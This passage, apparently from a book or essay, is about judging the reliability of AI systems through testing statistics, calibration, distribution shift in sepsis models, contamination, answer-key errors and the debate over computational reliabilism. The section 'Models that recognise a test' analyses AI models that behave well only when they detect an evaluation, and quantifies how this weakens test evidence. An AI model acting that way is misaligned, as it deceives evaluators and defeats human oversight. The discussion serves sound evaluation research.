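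The requirement is reasonable because aircraft fly a great many hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

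Engineers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

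A computer can run test cases for many neural networks much faster than the cases would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could go through the equivalent of those million years in about 16 months. But somebody has to check the answers. A radiologist who takes one minute per X-ray would need 500 hours to label 30,000 of them, and about 5,700 years of uninterrupted work to label 3 billion. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. They argue that the main doubts are then about the simulation and the answers testers compare the results with.

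A network that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays doesn't need this level of reliability. The problem arises when a developer claims that an AI system will almost never do something catastrophic. Kaur calculates that if the rate of harm is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without harm would not halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high. For such harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger sets of test questions and look for other kinds of evidence.

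### How much one flag means

The chance that a particular flag is wrong also depends on how common collapsed lungs are among the patients. Suppose an improved version of the network has a *sensitivity* of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of collapsed lungs. It also has a *specificity* of 95 per cent, meaning that it leaves 95 per cent of the other X-rays unflagged. If *v* is the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have a collapsed lung, then

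chance that a flag is right = 0.95*v* / [0.95*v* + 0.05(1 − *v*)]

The table shows what happens when three hospitals each run the network on 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The prevalence of collapsed lung might be 20 per cent among patients X-rayed at a trauma centre and 1 per cent at a clinic that X-rays people with a cough. The network is equally good at telling X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without one in both places, but most of its flags at the clinic are false. A missing flag is more reliable at the clinic, where about 1 in 1,900 unflagged patients has a collapsed lung, compared with 1 in 77 at the trauma centre.

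### Whether a score of 0.83 means 83 per cent

The radiologist would find it easier to judge a flag if the network's score were the probability of a collapsed lung. A network is *calibrated* if its scores work this way, so that of all the X-rays that score 0.8, for example, 80 per cent show a collapse. Training doesn't guarantee this. To check it, the company can group the 685 flagged test images by score:

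| Scores | Average score | X-rays | Collapsed lungs | Share collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 235 | 150 | 64% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.96 | 250 | 240 | 96% |

The network is well calibrated at the top and overconfident below. An X-ray that scores 0.83 has about a 64 per cent chance of showing a collapsed lung. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of images in each group. For these flags it is

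(200 × 0.25 + 235 × 0.16 + 250 × 0) / 685 ≈ 0.13

The company can correct the scores by relabelling the middle group as 0.64 and the lowest as 0.35, then checking the new scores on fresh images. But calibration isn't enough by itself. A network that gave every X-ray in the test set a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, since a tenth of them show a collapse, but useless for identifying which ones do.

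Calibration also depends on the population. In the test set, the odds of a collapsed lung were 1 to 9 before anyone looked at the X-ray. At the clinic they are 1 to 99, 11 times lower. If collapsed and healthy lungs look the same in both places, the odds after looking are also 11 times lower, and a corrected score of 0.64 should mean about a 14 per cent chance of a collapsed lung at the clinic. The clinic can make this adjustment if it knows how common collapsed lungs are among its patients.

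### Patients who differ from the test set

A test record also becomes less informative when the new patients' X-rays look different from those in the test or come from different machines. Such a difference between the cases a network was tested on and those it is used on is called *distribution shift*, and the statistical guarantee assumes there is none.

A widely used sepsis model shows how much a model's performance can differ between its developer's test and a hospital's wards. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical-record software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The model was a logistic regression rather than a neural network, but it was proprietary, so the hundreds of hospitals that used it relied on its test record.

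Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The model identified only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

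A change of patients was only part of the explanation. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can look accurate by following the doctor's judgement, although it is meant to anticipate it. Results also differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

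Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it did better than the original at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

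Even the better model performed differently across sites. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had false alerts for only 4 per cent of patients without sepsis, compared with 12 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20 per cent of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

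The result also depends on what researchers count. At the University of Michigan, 13 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert later developed sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only about 1 in 69 of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure is more useful to someone choosing patients for a watch list, and the second to a nurse who has to respond to every alert.

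Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. This is the most direct remedy for distribution shift, but it covers only the patients the hospital has had so far. Grote and colleagues cite COVID-19, whose early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Using a model can also change the data. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert would then seem right partly because it had caused the orders. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

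Hospitals therefore also need to monitor a network while they use it. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway, they can compare the network's flags with their own readings. If they skip the unflagged ones, the hospital has to have a sample of those checked. Suppose radiologists check 300 unflagged X-rays a month. At the network's original miss rate, they would find about three collapsed lungs. If the network began to miss twice as many, they would find five or six, which could easily be chance in a single month. Over a year, the difference between 33 and 66 would be hard to overlook, but the network would have been missing twice as many patients all that time.

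### Equal scores and different networks

Two runs of the same training program on the same images can produce different networks, because each run starts from different random weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that differed only in such random choices. Those that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina did about equally well on the usual test, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many different networks that meet its requirements equally well.

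The X-ray company could have the same problem. One copy of its network might rely mainly on the thin line at the lung's edge, and another on the lack of markings beyond it. The two signs almost always occur together in the test images, so both copies find 92 per cent of collapsed lungs. A hospital with an older machine, whose images are too blurred to show the line, would get good results from the second copy and poor results from the first. Testing both copies on more images like the original ones wouldn't help the hospital choose between them.

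The company can tell the copies apart by testing them on images in which the two signs appear separately, such as blurred X-rays or X-rays from machines it didn't use in training. Inspection can suggest which tests to run, as when it revealed that the COVID-19 networks relied on side markers. Each copy needs its own tests, because a good result for one set of weights is only weak evidence about another set from the same training program.

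### Test cases the network has met before

An overlap between the training and test sets, like the one that hid the X-ray network's 87 per cent detection rate for new patients, is called contamination. In general, if a share *c* of the test cases has leaked, the published accuracy is

*c* × (accuracy on leaked cases) + (1 − *c*) × (accuracy on new cases)

Only the last accuracy tells a hospital what to expect.

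A company can get a similar effect without any leak by using the test set to choose between versions. Suppose it trains 20 versions that would each find 92 per cent of collapsed lungs in the long run, and sells whichever does best on the 500 test cases. The winner would score about 94 per cent on average, by luck alone. Grote and colleagues therefore say that developers should use a test set only once, after they have settled on a network. The drawback is that the network can't learn from images kept for testing.

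Contamination is harder to rule out for language models, because their training data include much of the public internet. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it by asking physicists for 50 research-level problems whose answers weren't publicly available. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Many of the problems require formulas from specialised papers, so the researchers conclude that the model had memorised much of the literature. That is legitimate, since a physicist may look up those formulas too, but it would be contamination if the model had learned the answers to the problems themselves. The researchers can't exclude this entirely, because some of the physicists used AI tools to work out their solutions.

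The remedy is a fresh test that the developer hasn't seen, but it doesn't stay fresh for long. One of the 50 solutions appeared in print soon after the experiments, and the researchers have published all the problems, so later models may train on them.

### Errors in the answer key

Testers can only count a network's errors if they know the right answers. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems than it had. Consultation with the physicists who had supplied the problems revealed subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Its final score was 98 per cent. The uncertainty is still considerable because the researchers ran each agent only once on 50 problems. Even if the problems were a random sample, the interval would be roughly 90 to 100 per cent.

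*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in six widely used sets of physics questions. On three sets drawn from public sources, physicists reviewed 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed. They attributed four to the model and the other 148 to the question, the answer key or the grading. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key listed √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the review. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the reviewers also discarded flawed questions and kept only 116 of the original 202.

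Both groups looked for errors mainly where the model disagreed with the answer key. For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt by one model had been marked wrong. If a model's wrong answer matched an error in the key, nobody would have noticed, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high. Reviewers could measure this by also checking a random sample of the answers marked right.

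The same problem affects the X-ray network, whose answer key consists of radiologists' labels. Suppose the labels are right 95 per cent of the time. A network that is right 98 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would agree with the labels on

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 93 per cent

of the images, and would therefore seem worse than the radiologists. A network that had learned to copy the radiologists, including their mistakes, would agree with every label and seem perfect, though it would be right only 95 per cent of the time. To avoid this, the company could take its test labels from a better source, such as CT scans of the same patients, which show small collapses that are invisible on an X-ray.

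Errors in the answer key also limit how low a failure rate testers can demonstrate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 cases. Testers then have to investigate each apparent failure in a way that doesn't favour the network.

### Updates after the test

A test record describes only the version tested. Suppose an update raises the X-ray network's accuracy from about 95 to 96 per cent, cutting its errors on the 5,000 test images from 265 to 200. The update may have corrected 165 errors and introduced 100 new ones. The new version is better overall, but radiologists who have learned where the old one tends to err will now look for mistakes in the wrong places. Ferrario and Hatherley describe this as a loss of the user's accumulated calibration, meaning knowledge of when to trust a system rather than the accuracy of its scores. They also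 note that local data or update schedules can lead two copies of what seems to be the same system to behave differently at different hospitals. One hospital's good experience may then not apply to another's copy.

Repairing a fault carries the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this could make the program. They think the only way to become confident in the fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A hospital that has had 40,000 good results would not have to start counting again if an update changed only the colour of the flag, but it needs evidence about what changed before it can carry the old results over.

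The usual remedy is to test the new version on fresh cases and compare it with the old one case by case, because the average can improve even when the new version makes new errors. Hospitals can also run two versions side by side. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second sepsis model kept the first running silently, which allowed Wong and colleagues to compare both on the same patients. It is safer to run the new version silently until it has a record of its own. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

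### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. This is reasonable for an X-ray network, which receives only an image, but less so for a general-purpose AI model that can use clues in its instructions or surroundings to work out whether it is being tested. If training has led such a model to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, its test record is accurate but misleading. Volkswagen designed this flaw into some of its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

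The zero-failure bound shows how much evidence this removes. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share *q* of real cases, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. Its chance of failing a test case is then only *q*(1 − *r*), so *n* clean cases give an upper limit of about

*q* = 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

With 30,000 clean cases, the limit is 1 in 10,000 if the model never recognises a test, but only 1 in 100 if it recognises 99 per cent of them. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. Testers seldom know *r*, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't reveal it. Combining different tests may not help either. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, that strategy restricts what the tests can reveal together.

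Testers can make test cases harder to distinguish from real ones, for example by using records of actual work. They can also monitor the model in use. Researchers discovered the Volkswagen problem this way, by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the failure is catastrophic.

Internal evidence is therefore more valuable for such models than for the X-ray network. Barez and colleagues say that one reason to study mechanisms is that standard behavioural safety methods are not robust against deceptive models. A perfect test record, however long, does not change the probability of a flaw that appears only outside tests. An inspection that finds no flaw lowers that probability, provided the method can find some flaws of that kind. If researchers can find the internal activity that distinguishes tests from real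 use, they can also estimate *r* and work out how much evidence the test record provides.

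## The argument that reliability is enough, and the objections to it

Computational reliabilism is the view that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its outputs even if nobody can follow how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out the view in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) is the fullest statement of it.

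### What makes an output justified

Under the 2018 definition, after a set of good results, the next set is more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the first set than if an unreliable process produced it by luck. For example, suppose two programs have each read 20 X-rays correctly. One is right 95 per cent of the time, and the other tosses a coin and has been very lucky. The chance that the next ten readings are all correct is about 60 per cent for the first program and about 0.1 per cent for the second.

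Twenty correct readings are unlikely to come from coin flips, but a program can also be lucky if the 20 X-rays happen to suit it. Durán and Formanek therefore named four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experiments, and check that the results don't depend on arbitrary choices in the model. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked before and what experts think of the process.

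In the 2026 version, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to a range of *reliability indicators*, which are methods, metrics and practices that give reason to think the system is reliable. The system includes the people and procedures around the program, so a careless technician can make the X-ray system less reliable without changing the network.

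What counts as "most of the time" depends on which outputs we count. In the company's test, 95 per cent of all the network's outputs were right, but only 67 per cent of its flags were. At a clinic where collapsed lungs are rare, most flags would be false. A radiologist there would be justified in believing a flag if we count all outputs, but not if we count only flags. Counting only flags seems right, since the radiologist already knows that the network raised one. Epistemologists call the problem of deciding which cases to count the generality problem. In a 2025 article, Durán quotes Stefan Buijsman, who argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing the cases over which they measure reliability.

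Durán also distinguishes a track record from a propensity. A track record is the share of past outputs that were right, while a propensity is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including future ones. Two copies of the X-ray network with the same weights have the same propensity, even if one has read 40,000 X-rays and the other hasn't been installed yet. A network that has only read X-rays of adults might have a perfect record and a poor propensity to be right about children. Durán favours propensities, following the philosopher William Alston, but considers the choice unimportant for the chapter's argument. The choice matters to a hospital because it can calculate a track record from past outputs but has to infer a propensity. The indicators are meant to support that inference.

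### Three types of indicator

Durán now sorts the indicators into three types. *Technical performance* covers how well the program is built, tested and maintained. For the X-ray network, it includes the detection rate on new images, results on machines the company didn't use in training, and how the software handles a damaged file. Durán's example of a past failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed. A hospital that found similar faults in the X-ray software would have reason to distrust it, even if the hospital had not yet seen it flag an image wrongly.

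*Computer-based scientific practice* covers the concepts, theories and expertise that go into the system. Somebody had to decide whether a collapse too small to need treatment counts as a collapsed lung, and whether X-rays of patients lying down should be handled separately, since the air then collects in a different part of the chest. The network deserves more confidence if radiologists made these decisions and can defend them. Even good decisions may suit only one place. Durán thinks this explains the uneven results of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgement.

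Durán uses the term *social construction of reliability* for the process by which scientists and others come to accept or reject a system's outputs. Early in the pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known links between diseases, genes and drugs, to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would endanger patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely agreed, and the debate established which patients the proposal was sound for. The X-ray network would go through a similar process if radiologists elsewhere repeated the company's tests, published the cases it missed and argued about which patients it suits.

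Durán holds that no indicator guarantees reliability and that each matters more in some settings than in others. Durán leaves open how much weight each one deserves and which should prevail when they conflict. This is a serious gap in a theory of justification. If the X-ray network has excellent test results but most radiologists distrust it, both facts are relevant under the theory, but it provides no way to decide what to believe.

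### A network that sorted faces

Durán's test case is a network that sorted photographs of men into criminals and non-criminals. Wu and Zhang trained it on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 (*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, 2016). Of these, 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects, and the other 1,126 were supposedly neither.

The network classified 89.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with the 61 per cent it would have got right by calling every man a non-criminal. Durán gives the figure as about 95 per cent, mistaking the network's AUC of 0.954 for its accuracy. The AUC measures how well the network's scores rank criminals above non-criminals.

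Wu and Zhang checked whether the network had merely memorised a small set of photographs. When they gave the photographs random labels and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it can't rule out a shortcut. The police and other authorities supplied the criminals' photographs, while the others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that any difference between these sources matches the labels perfectly. A network that detected only the source would do very well with the true labels and no better than chance with random ones, which is what Wu and Zhang found.

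Wu and Zhang also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the network still classified 77 per cent correctly. But the noise doesn't hide a relaxed expression, and they report that their Chinese students and colleagues found the typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang had no data on the men's social and economic status, and they expected the network to do worse if they could control for it.

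Durán argues that the high score does not justify believing that a man is a criminal. Ptolemy's model of the heavens also made accurate predictions, although it was wrong about how the planets move. Developers can also inflate accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting a program's settings until the score improves. And a network can be technically correct, in that its outputs match the labels, even when there is no good reason to believe the labels.

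Durán thinks looking inside the network wouldn't help either. Wu and Zhang identified three measurements that differed between the two groups: the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and an angle between the nose and mouth. Even if somebody proved that the network relies on these, that wouldn't show whether men with curved lips commit crimes. Durán calls it circular to justify an output by citing the same functions that computed it.

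The argument about circularity is right, but Durán also mistakenly treats the AUC as evidence from inside the network. Calculating an AUC requires only scores and labels. The face network is therefore mainly an example of a bad test. Inspection could have helped, as Durán concedes in a footnote, because an explanation might show that the network ignores everything relevant to crime. That would be a reason to reject it, like the discovery that the COVID-19 networks relied on side markers.

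### Whether domain knowledge adds anything to reliability

According to Durán, the face network had technical indicators but lacked the scientific ones, because nothing in it drew on criminology, psychology or law. But a plain reliabilist, who cares only about how often outputs are true, could reject it too. If the network recognises where photographs come from, it has no tendency to be right about men whose photographs all come from the same source.

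Wu and Zhang's own arithmetic supplies another reason. They took the crime rate in China to be 0.36 per cent, and assumed that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4 per cent

So about 96 per cent of its positive results would be false, even if the test had been sound. Wu and Zhang offered this calculation to calm their critics, and said they opposed any practical use of the method.

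Domain knowledge still affects how much a test result should persuade us. Before the experiment, we might have given a 1 per cent chance that faces reveal criminality this well, and a 50 per cent chance that the two sources of photographs differ enough to produce the same accuracy. If both would explain the result equally well, the shortcut of telling the sources apart is still 50 times as likely after the experiment as a real ability. Radiologists already know that collapsed lungs are visible on X-rays, so the same accuracy from the X-ray network is much better evidence of a real ability, although the network may also have learned a shortcut.

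Judging whether the labels mean anything also takes domain knowledge. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person: before ever thinking of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. Anyone training a network has to label each photograph "criminal" or "non-criminal", and no labelling makes sense unless the face changes at one of these points or reveals a born criminal. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have taken convictions at face value. A collapsed lung is a much better target because it is either present or absent when the X-ray is taken.

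In both of these roles, domain knowledge helps us judge reliability. Durán requires more of it, and says Wu and Zhang would lack justification however accurate their network was. Suppose that one photographer had taken all the pictures in one studio, that the two groups had similar jobs and incomes, and that the network kept predicting convictions correctly in new cities, with few false positives. It would be odd for a reliabilist to deny that its outputs justified beliefs about who had a conviction. As London stresses in his medical argument, doctors were justified in believing that aspirin relieves pain long before they knew how it does so.

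Durán's demand applies better to the "law of normality for faces of non-criminals" that Wu and Zhang announced. A general claim about faces and crime has to fit with what else we know, and a list of correct classifications doesn't show that it does. Durán allows that we may later have reason to believe the output of pure data analysis, for example if a drug it suggests does well in clinical trials, but admits that the reliability then lies with the people who checked the output.

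### Rare errors that matter most

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán uses, came to think reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, Humphreys argued that the quality of a system's errors matters as well as their number. A "statistically insignificant but serious" error is too rare to change the success rate but bad enough that we should stop calling the system reliable. One example is a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

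An error rate can be misleading, as a comparison of two systems over 40,000 cases shows. System A errs in 2 per cent of cases, and each error causes a loss of 1. System B errs in 0.5 per cent, but one error in twenty causes a loss of 200 and the rest cause a loss of 1. The total loss is 800 for System A and 2,190 for System B.

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total cost | Expected loss per case |
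|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0.02 |
| System B | 190 | 10 | 2,190 | about 0.055 |

System B is right more often, but its expected loss is nearly three times as high. It would be the better choice only if the loss from a serious error were less than 61. The difference is easy to miss because serious errors occur once in 4,000 cases. A test of 5,000 cases would have about a 29 per cent chance of containing none, and system B would then look better in every respect.

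A reliabilist could reply that the harm errors cause affects what we should do, not what we should believe. System B's outputs are still true 99.5 per cent of the time. This answers part of the objection, but Humphreys also counts an error as serious if it undermines the belief that whoever made it "truly knows what they are talking about". If the X-ray network flagged a blank image, nobody would come to harm, yet a radiologist would wonder what it had been responding to in earlier images. Expected loss measures only the harm errors cause, not what they reveal about the system.

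Durán accepts that the objection is strong but replies that a serious error shows that some indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The right response depends on which it was. A face-recognition program that worked well until people began wearing masks had an indicator that was adequate only for bare faces, so border officials should suspend their confidence in it for masked travellers rather than abandon it altogether. When an indicator is incorrect, as facial measurements are for criminality, people must give it up once a better one is available.

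Sometimes nobody thought of the relevant indicator beforehand. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants doctors and scientists to debate such cases and to overrule the program when necessary.

An error might also be a random glitch. Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, and if it doesn't, it may have been random. This test is of little use for the X-ray network, whose frozen weights normally give the same image the same score. Not everyone can run a system again, either. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch, because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a number in a space too small for it. When a reviewer raised this case, Durán classed it as an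 incorrect indicator instead.

These rules are for revising confidence after a disaster, and Durán says they aren't meant to prevent one. The most useful rule for a hospital is to restrict confidence to certain conditions. If all ten of system B's serious errors involved newborn babies, and someone noticed the pattern, the hospital could send every newborn's X-ray to a radiologist. That would reduce the expected loss to about 0.005, provided the radiologist made no serious mistakes.

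Durán also thinks Humphreys asks too much. If one serious error were enough to discredit a system, we could hardly trust any method, even human judgement. Baricitinib's dangers for people with poor immunity didn't make BenevolentAI's proposal worthless for everyone else. This seems right, but it leaves open how many serious errors are too many, and a theory that requires truth only "most of the time" can't settle that.

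### Whether we can assess what we don't understand

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names three problems for the theory. One concerns "warrant transmission", or how a good practice justifies believing an output. Careful documentation is a virtue, but it isn't obvious why it should make a particular output more believable. Durán doesn't explain how indicators confer reliability, but compares them with the optics, skilled observers and scientific community that together make a microscope trustworthy. A reliabilist could test whether well-documented networks make fewer errors, and discard indicators that fail such tests.

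Alvarado also argues that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. They clearly are in one sense, since the X-ray network's weights make it accurate or inaccurate. But what makes a thing reliable can differ from the evidence that it is reliable, as with the thermometer. Durán and Jongsma don't apply this distinction consistently. They say that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing an algorithm's reliability, and propose adding it to the indicators. The theory is more plausible if transparency is one helpful indicator among others.

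Alvarado's remaining challenge, error-related opacity, is more serious. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". The fault may lie in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán's reply to Humphreys depends on finding out which indicator failed, which is hard to do from outputs alone. Engineers could trace the error to the "P" on the portable X-rays by editing the letter out, but only if they already suspected the letter.

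Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, goes further and argues that interpretability is a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability. Every estimate of error rests on assumptions that data alone can't prove, because infinitely many models fit the same data but predict different things about the next case. Scientists deal with this by preferring models with few assumptions, which they can list and criticise. Nobody knows which details of a deep network matter, so its list of assumptions may have to include billions of parameters and the training data, which makes it difficult even to say what we are assessing. Traditional models also usually come with a statement of the measurable conditions under which they apply, so their users know when to withhold a prediction. The X-ray network has no such statement, and it will produce a score even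 for an image that isn't an X-ray.

The best reply is statistical. If a hospital checks the network's answers on a random sample of its own X-rays, the resulting limit on the error rate depends on the sample, not on the number of weights. A network with 25 million weights is therefore as easy to assess in this way as a rule with two. Scorzato would answer that tomorrow's patients are never a random sample from yesterday's, which is true, but this applies equally to a simple rule. Understanding a network provides a basis for predicting which changes will matter. A hospital that knows the network relies on the thin line can expect trouble from a machine that blurs fine detail, whereas one that knows only the error rate has to test again. Interpretability therefore seems necessary for extending a claim of reliability to untested conditions, but not for making the claim in the first place. Scorzato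 also accepts that a network's reliability matters less when people can verify what it proposes by other means.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a program that explains the X-ray network may be as opaque as the network itself, and that a convincing heat map doesn't prove the explanation is true. They conclude that transparency only moves the problem elsewhere. That conclusion is too strong, because engineers can test an explanation by altering the image or the network's internal states. But such tests are evidence that the explaining program is reliable, so people who rely on explanations are usually relying on that program's reliability too.

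### Blind reliance and moral trust

Scientists often depend on work that they can't check, such as a colleague's statistics. Many philosophers think this is reasonable only because they can trust the colleague, who is accountable for the work. Inkeri Koskinen argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) that opaque AI doesn't fit this account, because scientists now depend on systems that aren't agents and can't be accountable. If no person understands how a system reached its result, it is hard to see who could vouch for the result, and relying on it begins to look blind.

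Durán and Jongsma reply to a similar worry about doctors by pointing out that physicians are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which they don't fully understand either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since some people do understand how an MRI scanner works. A better reply is that people can vouch for parts of the process. The testers can answer for the measured error rate, the company for the training data, and the hospital for which patients it uses the network on. Reliance therefore isn't blind within the tested range, but Koskinen's worry stands outside that range, where nobody can vouch for the network.

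Warren von Eschenbach objects in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that trust in the fuller, moral sense requires transparency, which a good record can't replace. A patient might want to know, for instance, whether a hospital's network prioritizes the sickest patients or the best insured, and correct flags wouldn't reveal this. Von Eschenbach doubts that current methods can make networks much less opaque to most people, and so recommends making the people and institutions around the networks more trustworthy.

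A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this, because computational reliabilism is a theory of when to believe an output. Reliability is at best enough to justify that belief, and trust can require more. For example, a radiologist can be justified in believing a network's flag on a scan while a patient has good reason not to trust the hospital.

### From believing to acting

Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it. They imagine a reliable algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because an infection could kill, even at the risk of treating babies who don't need it. Others would wait for the first symptoms, and risk treating too late, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe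 the algorithm and want to put safety first, but they still choose differently.

Patients' values matter too. An algorithm that ranks treatments by how long patients survive is of limited help to someone who cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma therefore want such systems to offer several suitable treatments, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. They note that the lack of a choice, not the algorithm's opacity, threatens the patient's autonomy, so a perfectly transparent system that offered only one treatment would be no better than an opaque one.

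The same holds when the X-ray network correctly flags a collapsed lung. A small collapse often heals without treatment, while draining the air means putting a needle or tube into the chest, which is painful and carries risks. Even if the radiologist has excellent grounds for believing that the lung has collapsed, the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to drain the air or wait.

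## Proving performance from a network's internals

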